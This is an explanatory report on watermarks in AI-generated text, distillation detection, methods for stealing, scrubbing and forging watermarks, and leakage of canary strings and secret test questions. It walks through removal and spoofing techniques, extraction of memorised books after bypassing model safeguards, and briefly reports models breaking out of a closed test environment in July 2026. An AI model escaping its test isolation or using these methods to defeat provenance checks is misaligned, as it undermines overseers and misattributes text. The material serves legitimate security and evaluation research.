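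In practice, the test requires the student model's weights and knowledge of what data the copier collected. The researchers fed the student the same traces it had trained on and recorded its most likely next token at every position, for 1.4 to 2.2 million scored tokens per watermark. An owner might get the weights if the copier publishes them, and might have the traces if the copier used accounts the owner can identify. The owner would have neither if the copier sells only the model's text output and gathered its data through many resellers.

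### When the suspect returns only text

Many of the same Meta researchers later studied this harder case. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, distilled the same DeepSeek teacher into students of 24 designs, each time using 1,900 reasoning traces marked with TextSeal. They first applied the 2024 text-only test, which looks for favoured tokens. It caught few of the students, so they developed another test that works as follows:

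1. Collect about a million tokens of the suspect's answers on one subject.
2. Take a small, clean model and calculate how its weights would change if it trained on those answers.
3. Make the same calculation for text that the teacher writes under the real key, and for text it writes under 999 decoy keys that it has never used in service.
4. Remove the kinds of change that text from ordinary models also causes, since these mostly reflect the subject and the format.
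5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first as each decoy. The method compares the text's overall effect on a model, so it doesn't need exact windows to recur.

The table shows the share of student models each test detected at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. There were 1,200 students for each window length.

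| Watermark window | 2024 token test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 29% | 79% |
| Two tokens | 12% | 66% |
| Three tokens | 1.3% | 45% |

In a smaller trial with SynthID-Text and a window of three, the new test detected 78% of 50 students and the old one 4%. The new test was also more robust when the teacher's answers were more predictable than usual, which leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence.

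However, detection works only if the copier relies heavily on the marked teacher. With a window of three and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark. It detected over 90% of students once the share reached 75%. The 2024 experiment succeeded with 10%, but its green list had a shorter window and biased the teacher's word choices much more strongly.

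The owner must also guess which subject to test. Chang and colleagues tested one group of 100 students, all distilled on a single mathematics collection, on several subjects. At the same false-alarm rate, the test detected 83% of them with new problems from that collection, 38% with problems from another collection, 10% with school mathematics, and 4% with programming questions. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against copying unless the owner knows what the copier was trying to copy.

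Further training can hide the mark from a text-only test even when that isn't its purpose. After students trained on unwatermarked general reasoning examples, the new text-only test did no better than chance. The mark was still there, because a test that used the weights and the original traces detected it in 95% of the students with a three-token watermark window.

The test can evidently miss a capable student even when no one tries to evade it. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the GSM8K problems, but with a window of three the test caught only 24% of these students at the one-in-1,000 level. Chang and colleagues argue that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so avoiding detection means giving up the benefit of copying. The weakest models in their table fit this argument, but the Qwen students do not.

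### Choosing words the student will learn

Ordinary watermarks pass to students by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one to do so as efficiently as possible. They start from a green list but use a stand-in for the student, called a proxy, to decide how hard to push each token. The change to a token's score is proportional to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

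where $q_t$ is the probability the proxy gives the token, $g_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and $L$ is the total probability of all green tokens. The formula estimates how much training on that token would increase the student's use of green tokens in the same context.

Suppose the proxy gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3, and all other words a combined 0.1. If every word except "overcast" is green, $L$ is 0.4. Then "grey" gets a push of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, and "overcast" gets a push of $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$. An obscure green word such as "nubilous", with a probability of 0.001, gets a push of only 0.0006. An ordinary green list would raise "nubilous" as much as "grey", which harms the text and teaches the student little, because the student will hardly ever write "nubilous".

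Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, conversation and programming. In the mathematics test, the teacher wrote solutions to 7,473 school problems. When the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of about 0.01 and the ordinary green list gave about 0.09. The new method also did better when the student came from a different model family than the proxy. When only part of the student's training data was watermarked, the new method still did better unless that part was small, in which case both signals were weak.

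A p-value of 0.01 can't be compared directly with TextSeal's $10^{-36}$ because the tests are too different. Xu and colleagues mostly test text that the student did not train on, and they use a conservative formula, $p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$, where $g$ is the observed green share among $n$ tokens. For 40,000 tokens that are 51% green, this formula gives a p-value of about 1 in 3,000, while the z-score gives about 1 in 30,000. They also did not compare their method with Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text.

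The method lowers the quality of the teacher's output because it changes the teacher's probabilities. Xu and colleagues expect providers to switch it on only for customers they suspect of copying. Other customers could then keep normal service, but the provider would have to identify the copier while the copying was under way.

A copier can also train a student by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts. A text watermark cannot pass to the student this way, because the student receives only scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a mark in the scores instead. Students trained on the marked scores picked up recognisable preferences in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems.

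### Newer watermarks and what they leave untested

Recent designs mainly improve detection of the watermark in the text itself. The detector in TextSeal, an earlier method by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, cannot identify which of the two keys produced a token, so it averages the scores from both, and the unused key adds only noise. Their *TextSeal2* (2026) fixes this by merging the keys into one before choosing the token.

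It also preserves the mark when a service uses speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. In this setting, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the detector recognised 89% of 200-token answers, compared with 71% for TextSeal and 50% for SynthID-Text.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes another way to vary answers. The provider holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request. Mistral reports that its detector recognises 91% to 95% of 256-token answers at the same false-alarm rate.

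The main experiments in *TextSeal2* and the results in Mistral's summary cover watermarked text but no distilled student. The comparison of window lengths showed that better detection in text may not carry over to students. Mistral's design might even make students inherit the watermark more weakly. With 16 sets of keys, the training text would contain 16 different preferences after the same words, and the student would learn a blend of them. If its preference for any one set were 16 times weaker, a test with that set would need 256 times as much text. Pooling the evidence from all the sets would recover some of the loss. Repeating Meta's distillation experiment with Mistral's watermark would be enough to test this.

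### The watermark in Claude's text

Watermarked text is now common for legal reasons that have little to do with copying. According to the Free Press Journal, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output wherever technically feasible. The rule took effect in August 2026. In July, Anthropic and several other large developers signed the accompanying code of practice, which has about 190 signatories in total. According to *TextSeal2*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's models also write watermarked text.

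The duty to mark text is separate from the duty to tell readers about it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the disclosure rule generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. The rule does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark covers every Claude model launched since 2 August, and the company has been adding it to older ones. It applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

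Anthropic acknowledges that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation done without Claude can remove the mark, and that some older models may not apply it reliably. It also says a positive result shows that Claude probably processed a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or only revised it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude tidied it. In response to such concerns, Anthropic said that light proofreading usually changes too few words for the mark to be detected, but that a translation by Claude carries the full mark.

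Anthropic says the watermark is meant to identify AI-generated text, and neither of its explanations mentions distillation. A text detector checks whether Claude helped write a single passage. It would probably find nothing in a student model's answers, because the inherited preference is so faint. To detect distillation, Anthropic would have to collect hundreds of thousands of tokens from the suspected model and apply a test like those from Meta. It could do this because it has the key.

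Meta's results suggest that a watermark of this type can pass to a student model, but how strongly Claude's would pass depends on details that Anthropic has not given. Anthropic says that the key works with "a few words that come before", and whether that means one word or four can decide whether a text-only test succeeds. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 predate the watermark, so a student trained on them alone would not carry it.

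Every customer's text carries the same kind of mark, which doesn't identify the account, so a positive test could not show who had collected the text. As Claude's writing spreads across the web, other developers will train on some of it without ever querying Claude.

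## Can text watermarks be learned, removed or forged by querying the model?

The watermarks that pass most easily to a student model are also the easiest for an attacker to learn, because students and attackers both learn from word preferences that recur in the text. An attacker who has learned a watermark can remove it from text (scrubbing) or add it to text that the watermarked model never wrote (spoofing). Success depends mostly on the length of the watermark's window and how much text the attacker has. Some reports of complete removal are based on samples too short to show what remains of the watermark.

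### Noticing the watermark

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for watermarks that require only prompting the model and reading its output. Each test checks for a side effect of one family of watermarks.

A green list depends only on the last few tokens, so the tester asks the model to finish a sentence with a word from a short list, and varies the sentence's beginning and the tokens just before the missing word separately. If the model is watermarked, certain endings make a word much more or less likely, whatever the beginning. Any model chooses some words more often than others, but without a watermark these tendencies change little with the ending. The tester then shuffles the results many times to see how often such a regular pattern appears by chance.

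Another family takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence, starting at a random point for each answer. The same prompt and starting point always give the same answer, so answers soon repeat. With $k$ starting points, $n$ queries produce on average

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}\right)$$

different answers. For 256 starting points and 1,000 queries, that is about 251. An unmarked model would give about 1,000 different answers, provided they were long enough.

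Watermarks in a third family switch off whenever a recent window recurs, so the tester compares the model's choices before and after the repeat. Gloaguen and colleagues found all three families easy to detect in open models. They also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, "at very little cost".

Christ, Gunn and Zamir showed in 2023 that a watermark can escape every test of this kind. Their guarantee covers any efficient tester $A$ without the key, even one that chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) uses the same standard, which in simplified form is

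$$\left|\Pr[A^{M_k}=1]-\Pr[A^{M}=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary model, $M_k$ is the marked one, and $A$ outputs 1 when it classifies a model as marked. The difference must be negligible for a key of length $\lambda$. Green lists can't meet this standard, because they change the model's probabilities.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, as do the proofs for undetectable triggers. The model begins each answer normally. Once the opening contains enough randomness, the opening and the key together determine the model's remaining choices. Such an opening almost never recurs, so the choices that follow from it almost never recur either. Short or predictable answers don't contain enough randomness to carry the watermark.

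A student model can't learn a watermark from choices that never recur. It could reproduce the watermark by memorising a marked passage word for word, but to write new marked text it would have to predict the key's output, which the assumption rules out. A watermark this well hidden would therefore be almost useless for detecting distillation.

### Learning which words the key favours

Anthropic has announced Claude's watermark, so an attacker doesn't need to test for it. The secret is the key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can learn many of a key's preferences without recovering the key itself. The attacker collects marked answers and compares how often each token follows a given context in marked and ordinary text:

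$$\frac{\hat p_{\text{marked}}(\text{token}\mid\text{context})}{\hat p_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{token}\mid\text{context})}$$

If "grey" follows "cold and" 93% of the time in watermarked text and 40% in ordinary text, the ratio is 2.3, so "grey" is probably green in that context. If "overcast" falls from 60% in ordinary text to 7% in watermarked text, the ratio is 0.12, so it probably isn't green. The ordinary text can come from the attacker's own model.

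An attacker can forge the mark by having a model raise the scores of tokens that are probably green as it writes, or remove it by having a paraphrasing model lower those scores. Jovanović and colleagues succeeded at each more than 80% of the time, with queries that would have cost under $50 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. Without the lowered scores, the paraphraser almost never removed the mark from long texts.

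The main watermark they attacked used a window of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ such windows, far too many for an attacker to learn separately. But to withstand editing, the scheme chooses its list of preferred tokens using only the token in the window with the lowest hash value, so the attacker can learn the preferences for one context token at a time. A variant that combined all three tokens was harder to forge but easier to remove.

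Jovanović and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the scheme except the key. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops much of that assumption. For a three-token context, its attack prepares eight guesses about which positions matter and uses whichever fits best at each step. Given 10,000 watermarked answers, the attack forged texts that were tested at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text. Detectors accepted 36% to 48% of the forgeries of green-list watermarks, but only 4% to 13% of those of SynthID-Text.

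Longer windows also made the watermark harder to forge. The detector ranked a forged text above an ordinary one 91% of the time with a one-token window and 61% of the time with a four-token window. Guessing would give 50%.

### Rewriting the text

An attacker who only wants to remove a watermark may not need to learn anything about it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested removal on six watermarks and three models, and counted a removal as successful only if the resulting text also passed an automatic quality check. The best general method was to have a language model rewrite the whole passage. On two of the models, this removed the SynthID-Text watermark from 178 of the 192 passages where the detector had found it, and 170 of those 178 rewrites passed the quality check.

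Li and colleagues then tested five removal methods that first learn which tokens the watermark favors, on four versions of the green list. The best method succeeded on 60% to 83% of passages, compared with 59% to 80% for an ordinary paraphraser. It beat the paraphraser by 13 and 3 percentage points on two versions and trailed it by 3 and 2 points on the other two.

Forgery depended on stolen information about the watermark, because rewriting text without it can't add the mark. One method's forgeries passed the detector 98% to 100% of the time, and about half to two-thirds of all its texts both passed and were of acceptable quality. The other method tested almost never produced text that passed. The test was small, with 100 texts per version.

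Zhang, Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their forgeries were often unconvincing, but they removed the watermark almost completely by using the stolen preferences to guide paraphrasing. The detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one 67% to 80% of the time after ordinary paraphrasing, but at most 55% of the time after guided paraphrasing. Their study had no quality check like Li and colleagues', and they acknowledge that their method damages the text considerably. This probably explains much of the disagreement about removal.

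### Removing the mark from a student

A copier can remove the watermark from the teacher's answers before training or from the student's output afterwards. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They used GLM-4-9b-chat as the teacher to generate 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, watermarked with a green list or SynthID-Text, and trained two Llama students on them.

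They tried three methods:

- Untargeted paraphrase rewrites every answer before training.
- Targeted paraphrase does the same but steers away from words the key seems to favour.
- Neutralisation trains on the original answers and lowers the scores of those words whenever the student writes.

The last two require knowing which tokens the key favors, and Pan and colleagues found a way to infer this from the student. They compare its predictions before and after training, averaged over many passages that end in the same word. The averaging mostly cancels what the student learned about the world, which depends on the whole passage, and leaves the watermark, which depends only on the last few tokens. The copier needs no further queries to the teacher and doesn't have to know which watermark the teacher used.

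The table shows results for the larger student, Llama-7b, and a green list with a one-token window. The p-values are medians for samples of 30,000 tokens. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of ten. The student scored 2.64 before training. Times were measured on eight H800 GPUs and averaged over all the watermarks tested.

| Method | p-value | MT-Bench | Preparation | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
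| None | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | 3.99 | – | – |
| Untargeted paraphrase | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.40 | 31.8 hours | none |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37.1 hours | none |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 | 3.6 hours | 0.007 seconds |

Targeted paraphrase removed the watermark but also most of what the student had gained from the teacher. The smaller student's MT-Bench score fell from 2.78 before training to at most 1.87 after training on paraphrased answers of either kind. Neutralisation kept the gains and took a tenth of the preparation time, but added about 3.4 seconds to a 500-token answer.

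In Pan and colleagues' own results, a faint watermark signal seems to survive neutralisation in the larger student, although they conclude that the method removes the inherited mark thoroughly. The student's median p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, as it would if a faint signal remained. If the trend continued, the p-value would reach about 1 in 45,000 with 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 600,000 that Sander and colleagues scored in their text-only test. In the smaller student, the green-list watermark showed no such trend, but SynthID-Text did.

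Neutralisation also leaves the student's weights unchanged. If the copier publishes the weights or they leak, the owner can get a model that still has the whole inherited watermark.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, avoid this by training a second student on cleaned text. They first make a weakly marked reference model by training on paraphrased answers. They then generate new training text by combining its probabilities with those of the marked student:

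$$P(\text{token}) \propto \frac{P_{\text{weak}}(\text{token})^{1+\beta}}{P_{\text{student}}(\text{token})^{\beta}}$$

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are the only options. The reference gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, and the marked student gives it 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the formula lowers that probability to 0.4, and a fresh model trained on such text should lose the preference for "grey".

For the version of the green list with the shortest window, one student model had a watermark detection p-value of $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The new method raised this to 0.25, while neutralisation raised it only to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. But for one version of SynthID-Text, neutralisation removed more of the watermark than the new method did.

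These tests used outputs of at most 512 tokens, too few to find a faint mark. The cleaned student kept nearly all its gains on a small mathematics test. With that same green list, however, it lost most of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, scoring 38.4 compared with 45.3 for the marked student and 37.7 for the untrained model.

### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without seriously harming the text. The attacker makes random changes to a marked answer and undoes any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all good answers to the question, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked text will rarely flag it either.

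The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an answer is still good, and that random edits can lead from one good answer to almost any other in a reasonable number of steps. Both assumptions are plausible for an essay about autumn, but less so for a difficult mathematical proof, since most small changes break it and a weak checker may not notice. Copiers especially want answers their own models couldn't have written, so they may struggle to judge them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

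The attack removed three text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. Li and colleagues had less success with a similar search, in which a program proposes rewrites and keeps the better ones. It removed 59% to 93% of detectable marks, but only 23% to 50% of all passages both lost the mark and passed the quality check. Having a language model rewrite the passage once worked better.

The theorem covers one answer at a time, but a copier may have millions. Pan and colleagues needed 31.8 hours on eight GPUs to paraphrase 200,000 answers once. At that rate, 16 million answers would take 106 days. If randomly editing each answer took as much computing as 100 paraphrases, a company with 8,000 such GPUs could finish in about 11 days, so the computing required wouldn't by itself stop a large company.

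Quality is a bigger problem. A loss too small to matter in one essay may matter when it affects every answer a student model learns from, as it did in Pan and colleagues' paraphrasing experiments. The copier also has to keep editing well after a detector stops flagging single answers, because even a slight excess of the favoured words in each answer adds up over the whole collection, and the student may learn it.

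### Forging the mark through a student

The method Pan and colleagues used to read a watermark from a student model can also be used to forge one. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a student on a watermarked teacher's answers and compares it with the student before training to extract the preferences it inherited. It then adds those preferences to an unwatermarked model's scores, whereas Pan and colleagues subtract them. The detector may then attribute anything that model writes, including fake news, to the teacher.

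In one test, a 3-billion-parameter student model imitated the green list of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The detector accepted 70% of the student's forged book reports and 75% of the teacher's own. When a 1-billion-parameter student imitated a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the detector accepted 99% of the student's forgeries and 79% of the teacher's text. Training alone brought that student's rate to 93%, and An and colleagues then strengthened the watermark to reach 99%.

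The attack was less reliable for SynthID-Text. It got the detector to flag 84% to 87% of creative writing but only 6% to 13% of book reports, about the same as the 7% to 9% flagged for unmarked models. That 7% to 9% rate is also a problem with the test, because the threshold was meant to flag only 1% of unmarked text.

Yi and colleagues forge the watermark by swapping the two models in their formula, so that the new training text exaggerates the mark. When they tested this on harmful requests, the teachers complied with 1% to 9% of them and the students with 82% to 97%, and the students' answers mostly carried a recognisable watermark. Ordinary distillation made the students nearly as compliant, so the forgery wasn't the cause. However, forgery could get a provider blamed for text its own model would have refused to write.

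Success rates for the same forgery method can differ widely between papers. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary text, detectors accepted 10% to 42% of forgeries made with Jovanović and colleagues' method in An and colleagues' tests, 6% to 19% in Zhang, Chen and colleagues', and at most 1% in Li and colleagues'. But Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, report 93% to 98% for one common green list. The versions of the green list differed, but Shen, Huang and Wan also collected 30,000 marked responses, three times as many as Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which probably explains part of the gap. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker collected too few responses.

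### What defenders can change

A provider that uses several keys at once, as in Mistral's design, makes each key's preferences harder to steal but also harder for a student model to inherit. Pan and colleagues observed the second effect when they trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with opposite green lists. The detection p-value rose from $4 \times 10^{-28}$ to 0.28. With randomly chosen keys, detection became harder as they added teachers, while the student's ability stayed about the same. A copier who buys answers from several companies gets the same protection, even without intending to.

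Changing the key at intervals might have fewer drawbacks for the owner. A forger would have to start collecting again after each change, while a copier who gathered all the answers within one interval would still train on a single set of preferences. The owner would have to keep every old key and test for each one, which adds chances of a false alarm and so requires a stricter threshold. With 12 monthly keys, a false-alarm threshold of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 12,000. The experiments on students described here keep each teacher's key fixed, so they don't show how well this would work.

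Shen, Huang and Wan redesigned the green list to resist both removal and forgery. A long window makes forgery harder but normally makes removal easier, because changing any token in the window can change the list. Their scheme, SEEK, gives every token a number from 1 to 6 and divides the vocabulary into six parts. Part 3, for example, uses one green list if any of the last six tokens has the number 3, and another if none does. When a paraphraser replaces one such token, another with the same number often remains in the window, so the list stays the same.

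After ChatGPT rewrote the text, the detector recognised 69% to 86% of SEEK's passages, compared with 50% to 60% for an ordinary scheme with a six-token window. SEEK was slightly harder to forge on creative writing, where the detector accepted 16% of forgeries compared with 19% for the ordinary scheme, and much harder on fake news, where it accepted 26% compared with 67%. When the ordinary scheme used a four-token window, the detector accepted 93% of forgeries on creative writing and 98% on fake news.

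SEEK may do worse against an attack designed for it. Each part of the vocabulary has only two possible green lists, or 12 in all, and the forgery method in these tests doesn't exploit that. The scheme is also less useful for detecting distillation. When Shen, Huang and Wan tried to forge the mark by training a student on marked answers, the detector accepted 9% to 16% of the student's texts, compared with 24% to 66% for the four-token scheme. They count the low rates as a success, but an owner trying to recognise copies would want the student to show the mark.

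Providers can also restrict access to the detector, as Anthropic does. Even yes-or-no answers help an attacker, who can check a forgery before publishing it or keep rewriting a passage until the detector no longer flags it. Exact scores help more, because the attacker can change one word and see from the score whether the key favours that word. Jovanović and colleagues left exact scores out of their study because such scores expose the green lists directly. Their main attack used no detector, so restricting access takes away useful feedback but doesn't prevent an attacker from learning the watermark from the model's answers.

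## Do canary strings and secret test questions stay secret?

Nobody can extract a test question from a model unless the model's training data contained the question or something derived from it. But testers can leak secret questions by sending them to a model's provider or by reporting scores too often. Models memorise some of the canaries and test questions in their training data, and customers can sometimes get the models to output them. Distillation makes leaks harder to spot, because a student model can inherit part of its teacher's unfair advantage on a test without inheriting the canary.

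### Measuring how well a model remembers a canary

Carlini and colleagues measure memorisation with a quantity called exposure. They pick the canary at random from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible strings and add it to the training data. After training, they rank every string in the set by the probability the model gives it, starting with the most probable:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary})$$

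Their sentence "The random number is 281265017" has nine random digits, so there are a billion candidates. The model ranked the true one first, which gives an exposure of $\log_2 10^9 - \log_2 1 \approx 29.9$ bits, the maximum for a set of that size. A canary ranked 1,000th would have an exposure of about 20 bits. A model that had never seen the canary would, on average, rank it in the middle of the list, and that rank gives an exposure of 1 bit.

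Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone needs when trying the candidates in the order the model ranks them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum score depends on the number of candidates. A three-digit code has only 1,000 candidates, so it can't score above 10 bits however well the model has memorized it.

A model may not write a canary even when the canary's exposure is high. In Carlini and colleagues' test, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the top-ranked number began with 2. A customer who sees only the model's text could therefore miss the canary.

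How well a model memorises a canary depends heavily on how often the canary appears in its training data. A small translation model completely memorised a canary that researchers inserted four times among 100,000 sentence pairs. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, trained on billions of word sequences. In that model, even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure (a measure of memorisation) of only 10, and the rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Today's language models are far larger and memorise more, but they may still retain little of a string that appears on one obscure page.

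### What reciting the BIG-bench string proves

The BIG-bench canary contains 32 hexadecimal digits, which allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. A model that recites it without searching the web must therefore have seen it in training, though possibly only in a blog post. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that many later tests use canaries that extend the BIG-bench one, so that developers who filter for the original would remove those tests too. The original string alone therefore can't show which test leaked.

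Recalling the test itself is better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a report that GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, recited large parts of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks checked. The four included simple arithmetic and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles.

Google filters its training data by searching for test questions rather than canaries. *Reasons to care about canary strings* argues that this misses discussions of individual questions, as well as tests Google hasn't thought of, which a canary filter would catch. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it catches a question even when the page has no canary. Both points can be true, and the commenter would use both methods.

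Many important tests have no canary. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four widely used examples: ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU. Adding canaries now would do little good, since the copies already online wouldn't contain them.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and on every unpublished question. According to the paper, if a model recites the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the private questions must have leaked. But a developer can easily pick up public files in a general web crawl without noticing. Using a different string for each part would show which one the model had seen.

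### Getting memorised text out of commercial models

Chat training makes models less likely to recite their training data, but the data is often still in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack that pushed ChatGPT out of its usual conversational style. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

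Newer models can still reveal text they were trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the text the models returned. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

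These results are only a rough guide to whether test questions can be extracted. A famous novel appears in training data many times, while a leaked question may appear only once. Ahmed and colleagues also had the books and could check each passage against them, which someone looking for an unknown test can't do.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7% of each book, counting every matching run of five words or more, and no run exceeded 26 words. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by other authors.

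That headline figure makes the recall look more continuous than it usually was. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matching text, and runs of at least 50 words made up only 6%. But the recall was clear for some books. GPT-4o, for example, wrote out 69% of *Coraline* in passages of 50 words or more.

Training on machine-written stories brought out very little memorised text, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores a model's ability to reproduce text it memorised earlier. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) agrees that fine-tuning can do this, but cautions that a fine-tuned model is no longer the model ordinary users talk to.

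Chat training may also stop a model from reciting a canary it has learned, so a chat model's failure to recite one is weak evidence that it hasn't learned it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version readily produced passages from books, and the chat version hardly did, but fine-tuning the chat version brought most of them back.

### Extracting the questions used in later training

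After general pretraining, developers train models on chosen questions and answers, and a leaked test would raise a model's score most at this stage. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models also reproduce this material. They sampled text from OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers publish their training data, and searched that data for the closest match to each sample. The models reproduced some questions word for word, including some used in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and never trains the model to copy the question.

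Many others came back with small changes, such as different numbers among the answer options. Barbero and colleagues estimate that a search for matching wording misses at least nine-tenths of what a search by meaning finds. Searching a model's output for the exact wording of leaked test questions could likewise miss most of them.

The technique doesn't directly apply to closed services, because it requires control over formatting that they don't give their customers. But it shows how test questions could reach a copier who has never heard of the test. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it scored close to a model trained on the original data on most of eight tests. The main exception was following instructions, where it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the other model.

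According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a major test made up of real programming problems, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that models can also produce predictable text they never trained on, so a match still needs a control. The paper counts a passage as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data. Test scores allow a similar comparison. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a trial in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of the recent ones.

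### Why nobody can extract an unseen question

Suppose an evaluator writes a question $Q$ and keeps it on a private machine. A developer collects training data $D$ without it, trains a model on $D$, and a customer collects answers $A$ from the model. If neither the data nor the customer's prompts depend on $Q$, then

$$I(Q;A) \le I(Q;D) = 0$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing the other. Training and querying can pass on information that is in the data, but they can't create information about a question that isn't. A million queries would therefore help no more than one. The model might happen to write a similar question, but the customer would have no way of recognising it as the secret one.

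This guarantee requires the question to be independent of the training data, and secrecy alone doesn't ensure that. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types and argue that keeping the test private prevents only the first:

| What gives the model an advantage | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | A crawler collects a published test | Keeping the test private |
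| The source behind the question | A secret medical question uses a published case report | Combining several sources in one question |
| An event that settles the answer | A "forecast" concerns something that happened before training ended | Asking about events still unsettled when training ends |
| A familiar pattern | A new word problem follows an old template | Changing names and numbers, and adding irrelevant details |
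| Answers found during the test | An agent finds the solution online or in the project's files | Isolating the test and reading the agent's logs |

Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Angulo and colleagues also had outside coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers, none of which addressed all five types.

### Testers can leak the questions themselves

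A provider can keep the questions that evaluators send to its model. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) cites a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 this way. This exposure doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions. The provider also may not receive the correct answers, though its staff or a stronger model could often work them out.

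This leak doesn't affect the first score on a secret test, because training ended before the questions arrived, but the provider could use the questions to train its next model. An evaluator can therefore put the same questions to several providers' models, as long as the providers don't share data. The evaluator needs new questions when any of those providers releases a successor.

Scores also reveal information. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied prediction competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where entrants submit answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions and see what share they got right. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can submit $k$ random lists of answers, keep those that get at least half right, and take a majority vote among them on each question.

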